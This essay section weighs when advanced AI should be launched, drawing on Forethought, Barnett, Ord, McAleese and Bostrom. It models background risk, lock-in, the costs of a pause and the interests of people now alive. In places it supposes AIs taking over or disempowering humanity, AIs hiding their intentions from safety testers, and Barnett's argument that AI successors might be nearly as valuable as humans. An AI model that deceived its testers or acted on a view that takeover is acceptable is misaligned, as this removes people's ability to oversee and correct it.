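### Whether people would aim for it

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people might achieve the best future by aiming for it, even if very few possible futures are that good. Similarly, very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them.

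Forethought doubts that people would come to agree about what is good, even with very capable AI advisers. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Today's broad agreement that health and wealth are good is weak evidence that people's values would converge, because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could break down once everybody has plenty and must decide how to use it.

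Another hope is that great wealth will make people generous, since there is only so much they can spend on themselves. Billionaires' giving so far provides little support for this. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

Trade between people with different values looks more promising. Those who want an ordinary utopia could have the Milky Way, and those who want as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. The bargain could fail if a few people held all the power, since none of them might hold the best values. It could also fail if some groups won concessions by threatening to create suffering.

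MacAskill used to put value given survival below 1%, raised his estimate to nearly 10% after encountering some of these arguments, and settled on 5–10% after studying them further. Because argument alone raised his estimate at least fivefold, it is a weak basis for precise comparisons, but any figure in that range leaves far more room to improve value given survival than to improve the chance of survival.

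### Lock-in

If later generations could always correct a bad start, the state of the world when advanced AI arrived would hardly affect how good the future would be if humanity survived. Critics of MacAskill's approach often say that the effects of today's choices will "wash out" over long periods, except for extinction, which nobody would be left to reverse.

The usual answer is that advanced AI could make other outcomes permanent too. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that such AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and have institutions pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in once its long-run fate, previously quite uncertain, has far fewer realistic possibilities. The feature may keep changing, as long as its path has become much more predictable.

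Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant government might keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal, then put the AI in charge of the robots that did police and military work. It would store copies of the AI in several places in case of attack, and use the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Past rulers could not do this because they died and could not fully control what their successors wanted. Longer lives and the ability to design the next generation's preferences would remove those limits. Even without a dominant government, whoever settled a star system first might keep it forever if it was easier to defend than to attack.

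Lock-in could start well before the technology is perfect. A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

History offers little support for such permanence, since every past empire and moral order has changed. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but eventually comes to rest. The comparison shows why past change does not guarantee future change, but it does not show that change is about to end. Locking in values would also require people to give an AI a goal and keep it fixed, which many safety researchers fear people cannot do. Forethought's rough guess is that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

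### How delay changes the value of the future

If lock-in is likely, the values and institutions in place when advanced AI arrives could last for a very long time, and a delay would matter partly because it would change them. Time for moral reflection could improve them. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had "no clue" what a good society shared with AIs would look like. Lawmakers who had to decide quickly what rights AIs should have, or who should own the resources of space, would not know what kind of society to aim for.

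Extra time could also spread power more widely. A small group with sole access to very capable AI might use it to seize control of a country, and slower progress would give other companies and branches of government more chance to stop it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests slowing AI development during the period when AI is speeding it up, postponing claims on space, and giving major agreements expiry dates. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped bring other countries in alongside the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements opened five years later and took four years.

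But a delay can also leave worse people in charge. One way to slow down safely is to let a single project get so far ahead that it can wait without losing its lead, and Forethought warns that such a project could become the core of an autocracy. Values might also get worse. Liberal values may have spread less because of moral insight than because of who won the wars of the twentieth century, or what suited industrial economies. If so, there is no strong reason to expect another century to improve values.

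The most ambitious proposal for using extra time is the "long reflection", which both Ord and MacAskill have supported. In Ord's version, humanity would first reduce existential risk to a lasting low level, then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries or more, to work out what kind of future to aim for before doing anything irreversible. Ordinary life, politics and science would carry on meanwhile. MacAskill now calls a similar condition "viatopia", in which existential risk is very low, many moral views flourish and society can steer itself towards the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are.

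A long reflection need not require delaying advanced AI. Someone who expects advanced AI to reduce other dangers might want to launch it first and reflect afterwards with its help, postponing only decisions such as who gets other star systems. The case for a long reflection supports delaying the launch if the launch is irreversible, or if competition would force those decisions soon afterwards.

The economist Robin Hanson has objected that many small choices add up to irreversible change within decades, so preventing such change for centuries would take far more intrusive global control than preventing a few specific catastrophes. An authority that strong might never give up its power, causing the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent. Centuries of moral reflection might also leave people disagreeing more than when they began, or produce an answer that those in power ignored. Defenders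 can reply that even unfinished reflection would expose some serious mistakes. That is a better argument for a modest version, with open debate and agreements that expire, than for waiting until everyone agrees.

### Early and late arrival compared

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* estimates how the arrival date of advanced AI affects the value of the future, given survival. It compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It assumes that AI does not take over, and that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of reaching a near-best future. Two researchers, named only as Mia and Will, estimated the probability of avoiding each of four failures, given that the world had avoided the ones before it. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the value of the future as a share of the best achievable. In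 the table, Mia's estimate comes first in each pair.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of the world by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Empowering enough people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
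| Resulting value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Both researchers rate arrival in 2035 highest. On Mia's figures, the future is worth 29% more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 93% more than if it arrives in 2045. On Will's, the differences are 54% and 58%. Mia's four factors for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the published 0.14. Correcting this would reduce her 93% to about 75% but leave the order unchanged.

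Early arrival scores worse mainly because a sudden jump in capability could leave a few people in control. Mia puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. Late arrival also scores worse, mainly because China is more likely to lead, which both researchers expect to produce more concentrated power and worse values. Mia estimates the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% for 2027, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. Readers who disagree about Chinese leadership, or trust American leadership less, would get a different result.

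Differences of this size can matter more than eliminating the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% whenever AI arrives. On Mia's figures, moving from the 2027 world to the 2035 world would raise expected value from 0.168 to 0.216, while removing all takeover risk from the 2027 world would raise it only to 0.21.

However, the table compares worlds in which AI arrives at different times for whatever reason, so it does not measure what a deliberate eight-year delay would achieve. AI might arrive late because progress is difficult, which would probably also slow the final stages and give institutions more time to respond. A ban could postpone AI without making progress any harder, and the final stages could then go quickly once the ban ended. Forethought also warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked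 2027 highest. Still, the estimates give a reason to doubt that value given survival simply rises with time.

### If AIs inherited the future

Forethought's comparison sets the value of a future after an AI takeover at zero. In 2025, Matthew Barnett challenged the thinking behind that assumption. He describes the usual argument for delay as applying Bostrom's astronomical-waste reasoning to AI. He thinks that reasoning works for an asteroid that wipes out all complex life, but that AIs that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, perhaps across many galaxies.

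A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally has no basic reason to prefer humans to other beings that can feel or have preferences. If the AIs flourished, the future would keep much of its value. Barnett compares this to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next. He agrees that the deaths of everyone now alive would be terrible, but denies that the end of the human species would be an additional, astronomical loss. He concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the species, even if its supporters believe otherwise. Without that preference, the main question is how delay affects people now living, who could miss out on medical advances while they wait.

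He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for example by arguing that AIs would lack consciousness or that misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. But he objects that advocates seldom make these arguments or offer evidence for them.

Forethought agrees with part of the logic. Reducing the risk of AI takeover improves the long-term future only if an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is a judgement about quality. Forethought extends the point to extinction from other causes. It thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived. Even if none did, it thinks aliens would have about an even chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. If these successors were as good as we are, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

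How much this weakens the case for delay depends on how valuable an AI civilisation would be relative to a human one. In the fixed-end example, a delay raises the chance of survival from 50% to 51% and the future lasts a million years. The break-even delay is about 19,600 years if a takeover leaves nothing of value, about 6,600 years if an AI civilisation would be half as valuable as ours, and about 1,050 years if it would be 90% as valuable. These percentages are invented, but with them Barnett's objection defeats the case for a 1,000-year wait only if an AI civilisation would be more than about 90% as valuable as ours. If the two would be equally valuable, preventing a takeover does nothing to improve the long-term future, and if the AI civilisation would be better, preventing it makes that future worse.

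One reply is that AIs may not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them might be worth no more than an empty one. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI risk believe consciousness depends on how a mind processes information, so a computer could have it. He also thinks some AIs will have complex preferences, which matter morally under his version of utilitarianism. Nobody knows who is right, and that uncertainty gives human survival some extra expected value, provided nothing suggests that conscious AIs would be far better off than humans. But the reply rests on the value of consciousness rather than of humanity, so good evidence that AIs were conscious would undermine it.

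Others reply that AIs' values matter more than whether AIs can feel. Children inherit much of their parents' culture and biology, so their values tend to resemble those of the people they replace. An AI that seized power might value almost anything. If only a narrow range of goals leads to the best futures, a civilisation pursuing arbitrary goals would almost certainly not reach one. Barnett objects that real AIs will not have arbitrary goals, because developers train them on human writing and shape them in other ways. He also asks whose values should set the standard, since people disagree with one another and with their descendants.

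Under this reply, AIs with good enough goals would still be acceptable successors. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the narrow-target argument, because if a good future requires very precise values, being human may not bring people close enough to them either. Forethought concludes that the common view that humans, but not AIs, would converge on the same values is less plausible than it looks. The reply is strongest when applied to an AI whose training has gone badly wrong, and supporting it requires evidence about the goals that training actually produces.

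Some people accept that they are partial to humanity. One commenter told Barnett that he valued human civilisation above an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argued that people have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something to the next few, so they have no right to hand that inheritance to machines. Barnett doubts that most people care so much about the species. He offers a choice between two futures. In one, everyone now alive gets 100 years of utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by conscious aliens. In the other, they get two years of misery, then die painfully and are replaced by new humans. He expects most people to choose the utopia, though he admits the case is not much like AI.

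Partiality towards humans is a coherent reason to prevent a takeover, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. But anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that impartial concern for all future well-being is enough to justify delay. They also have to specify which humans they favour. If they include all future generations, the long future still counts and long delays can be worthwhile. But the same partiality can be a reason to launch early if it is mainly towards people alive today, as it is for Barnett.

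## What can go wrong during a long wait

In the online exchange, the commenter who would have relaxed a decades-old ban agreed that waiting 200 years would be worth it if it worked, but doubted that civilisation would grow wiser in the meantime. Such a long pause also looked dangerous to them, because they thought every decade adds "another percentage point or three" of existential risk from nuclear war, pandemics and other sources.

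### The price of 200 years

If civilisation has a 2% risk of not getting through each decade, its chance of getting through twenty decades is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If advanced AI launched today would have a 50% chance of going well, that chance must rise to 0.5/0.67, or about 75%, by the end of the wait for waiting to be as good as launching now. The table shows the same calculation for the commenter's whole range.

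| Background risk per decade | Chance of surviving 200 years | Survival probability needed at the launch, starting from 50% | Longest wait worth a gain from 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 82% | 61% | about 20 years |
| 2 points | 67% | 75% | about 10 years |
| 3 points | 54% | 92% | about 6.5 years |

At these rates, waiting 1,000 years to gain one percentage point is a very bad trade. Even at a risk of 1% a decade, civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, so waiting for a launch that was certain to succeed would still be worse than launching today with an even chance of success.

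If the risk of catastrophe is 2% per decade, civilisation has only about a 67% chance of getting through a 200-year wait without one. Someone who thinks advanced AI already has a 70% chance of going well should therefore reject such a wait, even if civilisation became wise enough to guarantee that AI went well afterwards.

### How large background risk is

The commenter's range is a guess, and most published estimates are at or below the bottom of it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, relies on the estimates that Ord gave in *The precipice* for the chance of existential catastrophe over a century. Those for causes other than AI are:

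| Cause | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |

If these risks are independent, they combine to about 8.7% a century, or 0.9 percentage points a decade. Civilisation would have about an 83% chance of surviving 200 years, so a starting survival probability of 50% would have to rise to 60% to offset this risk. Stern's figure of 0.1% a year gives almost the same total.

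Nuclear war, the first danger the commenter mentions, adds only about a hundredth of a percentage point per decade on Ord's figures. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, if civilisation eventually recovered. Engineered pandemics add about a third of a point. More than half of the total comes from the two rows for unforeseen and other dangers, and there is little to check those estimates against.

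The estimate for natural causes rests on much better evidence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite a study that used the record of past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals to put the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of extinction over 200 years would be less than 0.03%. Almost all the risks that matter for a long wait are therefore human-made, and these have only a short history.

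*Pause For Thought* is much more pessimistic, putting the chance that people without AI end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century at more than 50%, compared with about 20% for AI destroying the world. A constant risk of 50% per century is nearly 7% per decade. But this figure includes economic and political decline, from which a country can recover, so it can't simply replace Ord's in the calculation.

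It also matters whether a risk builds up steadily or comes with a particular event, such as the arrival of a new technology. Using Ord's figures, McAleese estimates that the steady risks, such as nuclear war and asteroids, total about 0.003% a year. He concludes that if these were the only risks, a delay of 1,000 years would be acceptable. But over that time, a risk of 0.002% a year would be enough to cancel a rise in survival probability from 50% to 51%.

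### When to stop waiting

Binder's 2021 model gives a rule for how long to wait. Let S(t) be the chance that civilisation survives a wait of t years, and p(t) the survival probability if it then launches. The chance of getting through both is S(t) × p(t). Background risk reduces S at a yearly rate b, so S′ = −bS, where the prime means the rate of change per year. The combined chance therefore changes at the rate

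S(t) × (p′(t) − b × p(t))

which is positive as long as

p′(t)/p(t) > b

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional yearly gain in survival probability exceeds the yearly background risk. The best time to launch is when the two are equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from launching AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its remaining level each year, while background risk is 0.2% a year. In the first year, safety work raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50% to about 52.5%, a proportional gain of 5%, or 25 times the background risk. After about 51 years, the risk from AI is down to about 4%. Another year of safety work would then reduce it by only about 0.2 points, which no longer outweighs the background risk of waiting.

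| Length of wait | Risk from AI at the launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 20 years | 18% | 96% | 78% |
| 51 years | 4% | 90% | 87% |
| 100 years | 0.3% | 82% | 82% |
| 200 years | almost none | 67% | 67% |

Waiting 200 years is much better than launching at once but much worse than waiting 51. By the second century of waiting, there is almost no AI risk left to remove, so further delay exposes civilisation to other dangers for very little benefit. If safety work removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be about 110 years. The launch would then carry a 17% risk, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch would be 67%.

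If background risk never falls below some positive level, launching eventually is always best in Binder's model, no matter how dangerous AI remains, because waiting forever makes a catastrophe certain. If the chance of surviving an immediate launch is 50% and background risk is 0.2% a year, waiting more than about 350 years is worse than launching immediately, even if the wait makes AI perfectly safe. The rule can give the wrong answer when progress is uneven. For example, if safety research stalls for ten years before a breakthrough, it may be right to wait through the stall.

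Binder also points out that governments may care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war. With the other numbers unchanged, it does best to launch after about 22 years, when AI still carries a 17% risk. Publishing a new safety technique could then backfire. If the technique reduced the risk from 20% to 15%, the government would want to launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 4%.

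AI that is already in use can add to the danger of waiting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company close to building AI that outperforms top human experts. Pausing development stops the risk from creating stronger models, but the risk from running existing ones continues. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company to a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. If existing models alone carried that much risk, the chance of catastrophe during a year's pause would be about 11%, as much as in nearly 60 years of background risk at two percentage points a decade. The 1% is a proposed limit, not an estimate of the danger, but the calculation suggests that a long pause would be much safer if it began before such models existed, or if companies also stopped using them.

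### What a successful launch would remove

All these calculations assume that background risk ends once advanced AI has arrived safely. The usual reason, which McAleese gives, is that a superintelligence that shared human goals would not be a threat itself and could prevent other catastrophes, for example by deflecting asteroids or helping people handle dangerous inventions. This is plausible for a system far beyond human ability, but less so for AI that only matches people.

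Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts ignoring background risk as a common error in estimates of the value of preventing a catastrophe. Ignoring it makes waiting look safer than it is. But assuming that a launch would end background risk can overstate the case for launching early. If the danger of nuclear war were the same before and after the launch, launching early would not avoid it. If the aim is for civilisation to reach some distant date, background risk is a reason to launch sooner only to the extent that the launch would reduce it. If a successful launch would only halve a background risk of 0.2%, the best wait in the earlier example grows from 51 years to about 65.

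McAleese thinks the strongest reason to hurry is that other dangerous technologies, such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, are on the way. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help with all of them, but if it comes last, people must deal with the others on their own and then still face the risks of launching AI. Using Ord's figures, he puts the combined risk from these technologies and other unforeseen dangers at about 8% this century, similar to Ord's 10% for AI. He therefore thinks a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise, although a shorter one might reduce the total risk.

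But we can't work out how long to wait from the similarity of 8% and 10%, because Binder's rule compares yearly changes. An 8% risk spread over a century is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. McAleese assumes that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of safety research would lower it by about one point. Under those assumptions, it is best to wait the full 50 years that the research would take. A steady one point a year is optimistic, since the last few points are likely to be harder to remove than the first. But waiting would still be justified if progress were several times slower.

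The best time to launch advanced AI changes if another dangerous technology is close. If that technology has a one-in-30 chance of causing catastrophe when it arrives, launching AI just before it might avoid about three percentage points of risk, equal to just over three years of safety work at McAleese's rate. Once people have survived the technology's arrival, it is no longer a reason to hurry. McAleese prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that AI can be delayed without leaving people exposed to other dangers.

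### Growth as a way out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology down can make a catastrophe more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Society passes through each level of technology once, so moving faster means spending less time at the dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year. The total risk is about 18% if that stage lasts a century and about 9.5% if it lasts 50 years.

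In this model, permanent stagnation eventually ends in catastrophe if the yearly risk never falls, even if that risk is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. It might be safer at first, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

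Speed helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from dying, so a sensible government will give up more consumption for safety as its country grows richer. As a result, the yearly risk rises for a while before falling towards zero. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. In their model, civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer.

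A simulation illustrates the argument, with today's risk to civilisation set at 0.1% a year and beginning to fall in about 25 years. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, holding technology at today's level for 200 years before letting it continue would lower the chance to about 53%.

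Under a ban on advanced AI, however, other technologies such as vaccines and clean energy could keep improving, and the country could keep getting richer and spending more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such differential progress may reduce risk more than changing the pace of technology as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of differential progress could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world. The argument for growth would still count against delaying AI to the extent that AI would speed up protective technologies too.

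The result also weakens when the danger comes from introducing a technology, as it largely does with transition risk from AI. In the simplest version, developing each new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. Playing faster does not change the number of rounds or the total risk, but stopping before the most dangerous rounds lowers the risk. Speed can also increase the risk if several risky experiments are more dangerous together than one after another. Good policy can make faster progress safer in some of these cases, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim that it always will.

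In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. This is a good argument against halting science in general, but it does not show that advanced AI should come sooner.

The argument that growth eventually brings safety also relies on governments responding sensibly to danger. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the research, objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that getting richer need not make them less afraid. If that is right, growth could give rival states more to spend on weapons without making them more careful. A long delay would then do less harm than the model implies, because the safer stage that growth was supposed to bring might never come.

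### A pause that never ends

A pause can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany adopted a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a broader decision to close all its plants. In the United States, companies may still build nuclear plants, but regulators have tightened the rules so much that capacity has barely grown since 1990. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the one scientists agreed to in 1974 on some experiments with recombinant DNA.

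A pause on AI would be especially hard to end. If the law required companies to prove that a system was safe, they might fail for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions from testers. Chips would probably keep improving during the pause, so ending it could cause a sudden jump in what AI could do. The longer the pause lasted, the bigger that jump might be, and the more reluctant governments might become to allow it. People who feared for their jobs could also support the pause long after the original safety concerns had faded.

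On the impersonal view, even a modest chance that the pause never ends matters. Suppose that chance is 10% for a 200-year pause, and that a future without advanced AI is worth almost nothing compared with the best one. At two points a decade, the survival probability needed at the launch then rises from 75% to 83%. The increase is smaller if people could build a good long-term future without advanced AI. A review date would help only if the government holding the review were willing to end the ban.

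### Enforcement and tyranny

A ban aimed at large data centres would become less effective as computing got cheaper. The price of computation has historically halved every two or three years. At that rate, if a policy made chips eleven times more expensive, computation would return to its earlier price in only about a decade. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed. Opponents of long bans therefore expect that governments would eventually have to monitor small laboratories and ordinary computers and restrict the publication of research.

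Bostrom has described an extreme form of surveillance in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, and computers analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. Even if a state this powerful eventually fell, some of the damage might remain. Decades of communist rule changed the political culture of the former East Germany, where people are still more likely than those in the west to vote for socialist politicians.

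About a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so repressive government is a realistic danger. But a ban would lead to global tyranny only if countries accepted tyranny in order to keep the ban, and most would probably rather let it lapse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments try to enforce a ban for centuries, and a 10% chance that doing so creates a lasting world tyranny. The combined risk is 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why proposing a pause can be much less dangerous than continuing one no matter what happens.

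A less dramatic view, based on history, is that a long ban on AI would most likely slow progress while people's lives still gradually improved. The United States completed no nuclear plant begun after 1978 until 2023. Few people in 1978 would have expected this, and it happened without a war, economic collapse or a police state. Regulation made new plants uneconomic while the rest of the economy kept growing. Governments and public opinion have also held back human cloning and research on geoengineering without taking over the rest of society.

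These precedents make a police state look less likely, but most of them have lasted only about 50 years, so they offer some guidance on a century-long ban and very little on one of 1,000 years. AI is also unusual because people can copy it easily and may gain enormous wealth from it. Even a police state might not manage to enforce a ban for centuries, since it too would have to persuade each new generation of officials to keep it, and an ordinary law that people believed in might last longer.

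### Collapse and a later race

One participant in the online exchange raised the danger that the present order might collapse and leave desperate successor states racing to build AI, though they didn't think it likely. Another replied that the chance was low over a few decades, which is a weaker answer when the plan covers 200 years.

A collapse of this kind affects the chance of surviving the launch of AI, so estimates of background risk leave it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 90% chance of going well after 200 years if good institutions last, but only a 30% chance if reckless states build it after a collapse. If the chance of collapse is 20%, AI has a 78% chance of going well on average. Civilisation also has to survive the wait. With a background risk of 2% per decade, the overall chance of success is 52%, barely better than the 50% chance from launching now. If the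 chance of collapse is 25%, the overall chance falls to about 50%, and waiting gains nothing.

Cheap hardware would make a race to build AI more dangerous if the race started late. McAleese warns that if chips keep improving while AI development is paused, many more groups will be able to afford to build superintelligence, including some with no money for safety and some too small for regulators to notice. He suggests slowing hardware progress as well. A collapse severe enough to destroy the factories that make advanced chips could instead delay AI further. The most dangerous case is a partial breakdown in which countries stop trusting one another but still have the computers needed to build advanced AI.

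### Whether a world that could wait would be safer

One participant in the exchange argued that the usual background risk would not continue throughout a long pause, because a world that could coordinate a ban for centuries without falling into poverty or tyranny could probably also prevent nuclear war and extinction-level pandemics. The remaining dangers would be natural disasters, a drift back to authoritarian rule, destructive ideological conflict and some unforeseen threats.

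If such a world eliminated the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, Ord's remaining estimates would add up to about 5.5% a century. The chance of surviving 200 years would rise from 83% to 89%, and the survival probability needed at launch would fall from 60% to 56%. Most of the remaining risk is in Ord's categories for unforeseen and other dangers. A well-coordinated world might reduce those too, but nobody can say by how much.

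The reply describes a pause that has already succeeded, but a government today can only try to start one. In the early decades, before anyone knows whether cooperation will last, the background risk might be as high as it is now. Stopping AI may also require different abilities from preventing a pandemic. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so a small group of countries could restrict the supply, but they might be unable to control every biology laboratory.

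The argument that people would muddle along also makes this reply less convincing. If a ban lasted because rules had slowly built up, as happened with American nuclear power, its survival would not show that countries had learned to cooperate. The risk of tyranny would be lower, but there would be little reason to expect a lower risk of war. If the ban instead required close cooperation among all the major powers, its success would be a good sign that they could prevent other catastrophes, but the ban would be much harder to achieve. Supporters of a long delay therefore can't assume both that a ban would be easy to sustain and that its survival would show the world had become much safer.

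## What delay costs people alive today

Many people alive at the start of a long delay would die before it ended. They would miss whatever advanced AI might have done for them, even if civilisation survived the delay and the launch went well. Bostrom tries to measure this loss in his 2026 working paper on the timing of superintelligence. He counts only people who already exist and looks for the launch date that would give them the most years of good life. He leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

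### The 97% threshold

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

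If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill healthy young people. But the highest acceptable risk depends heavily on how much medicine improves. It would be 33% if a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, and 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

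The calculation does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and Bostrom has told critics that reading it that way could be highly misleading. At a 90% risk, launching now would raise people's average remaining life from 40 years to 140, but there would be a 90% chance that everyone dies at once. The calculation also does not show that now is the best time to launch. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under his formula would be in about 15 years, when the risk would have fallen from 90% to about 19%.

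### The best date for the living

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about one in 40 of the people now alive dies before it happens. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance. In Bostrom's basic model, that is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 3%. If it removes a tenth each year, they should launch at about 19%, and if it removes a hundredth, at about 69%. These thresholds don't depend on the starting risk, which affects only how long it takes to reach them.

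Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several steps. The table applies his formulas to a case where safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% | Best wait if risk starts at 80% |
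|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life and safety progress | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | about 1 year | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference to the 97% threshold. The 3% rate represents pure impatience, since the model accounts separately for the chance of dying first. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. Success is then less than twice as good as never launching, compared with 35 times as good without discounting, so people have less reason to gamble. The threshold falls to 61% at a discount rate of 1.5%, and to 32% at 5%. The 97% figure therefore applies only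 to people who care as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year.

When safety progress is slow, discounting can lengthen the wait much more. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% of its remaining level each year, the best wait is about 14 years without discounting and about 76 years with it. Most people alive today would be dead by then, but on these assumptions even they would be better off living out their ordinary lives than facing an early launch.

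A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry, because each year of waiting postpones it. The prospect of that life can also reverse the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the improvement sooner. If life after the launch were ten times as good and the risk started at 50%, discounting at 3% would shorten the best wait from about nine years to about four. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, it would still be best to wait about three and a half years, because at first safety work would raise the chance of reaching that life faster than deaths reduced it.

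The last row allows for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this diminishing value with a standard curve fitted to research on how people value length of life. In the version he uses, doubling a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years makes it only about 67% more valuable. Someone who values years this way is more cautious, so the best wait is somewhat longer.

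### Priority to the worst-off

People in different circumstances have conflicting interests, which these averages don't show. In the basic model, with a 50% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live does best if the launch comes in about four months, while someone with 60 years left does best if it comes in about 13 years. People who are very poor or in constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

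Many approaches to social policy give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, because the old and the sick cannot wait for a safer launch. He also thinks that people in poorer countries have fewer years left on average than people in richer ones, even though they are younger, because their lives are shorter. Their younger populations would therefore not give poorer countries a reason to prefer a later date.

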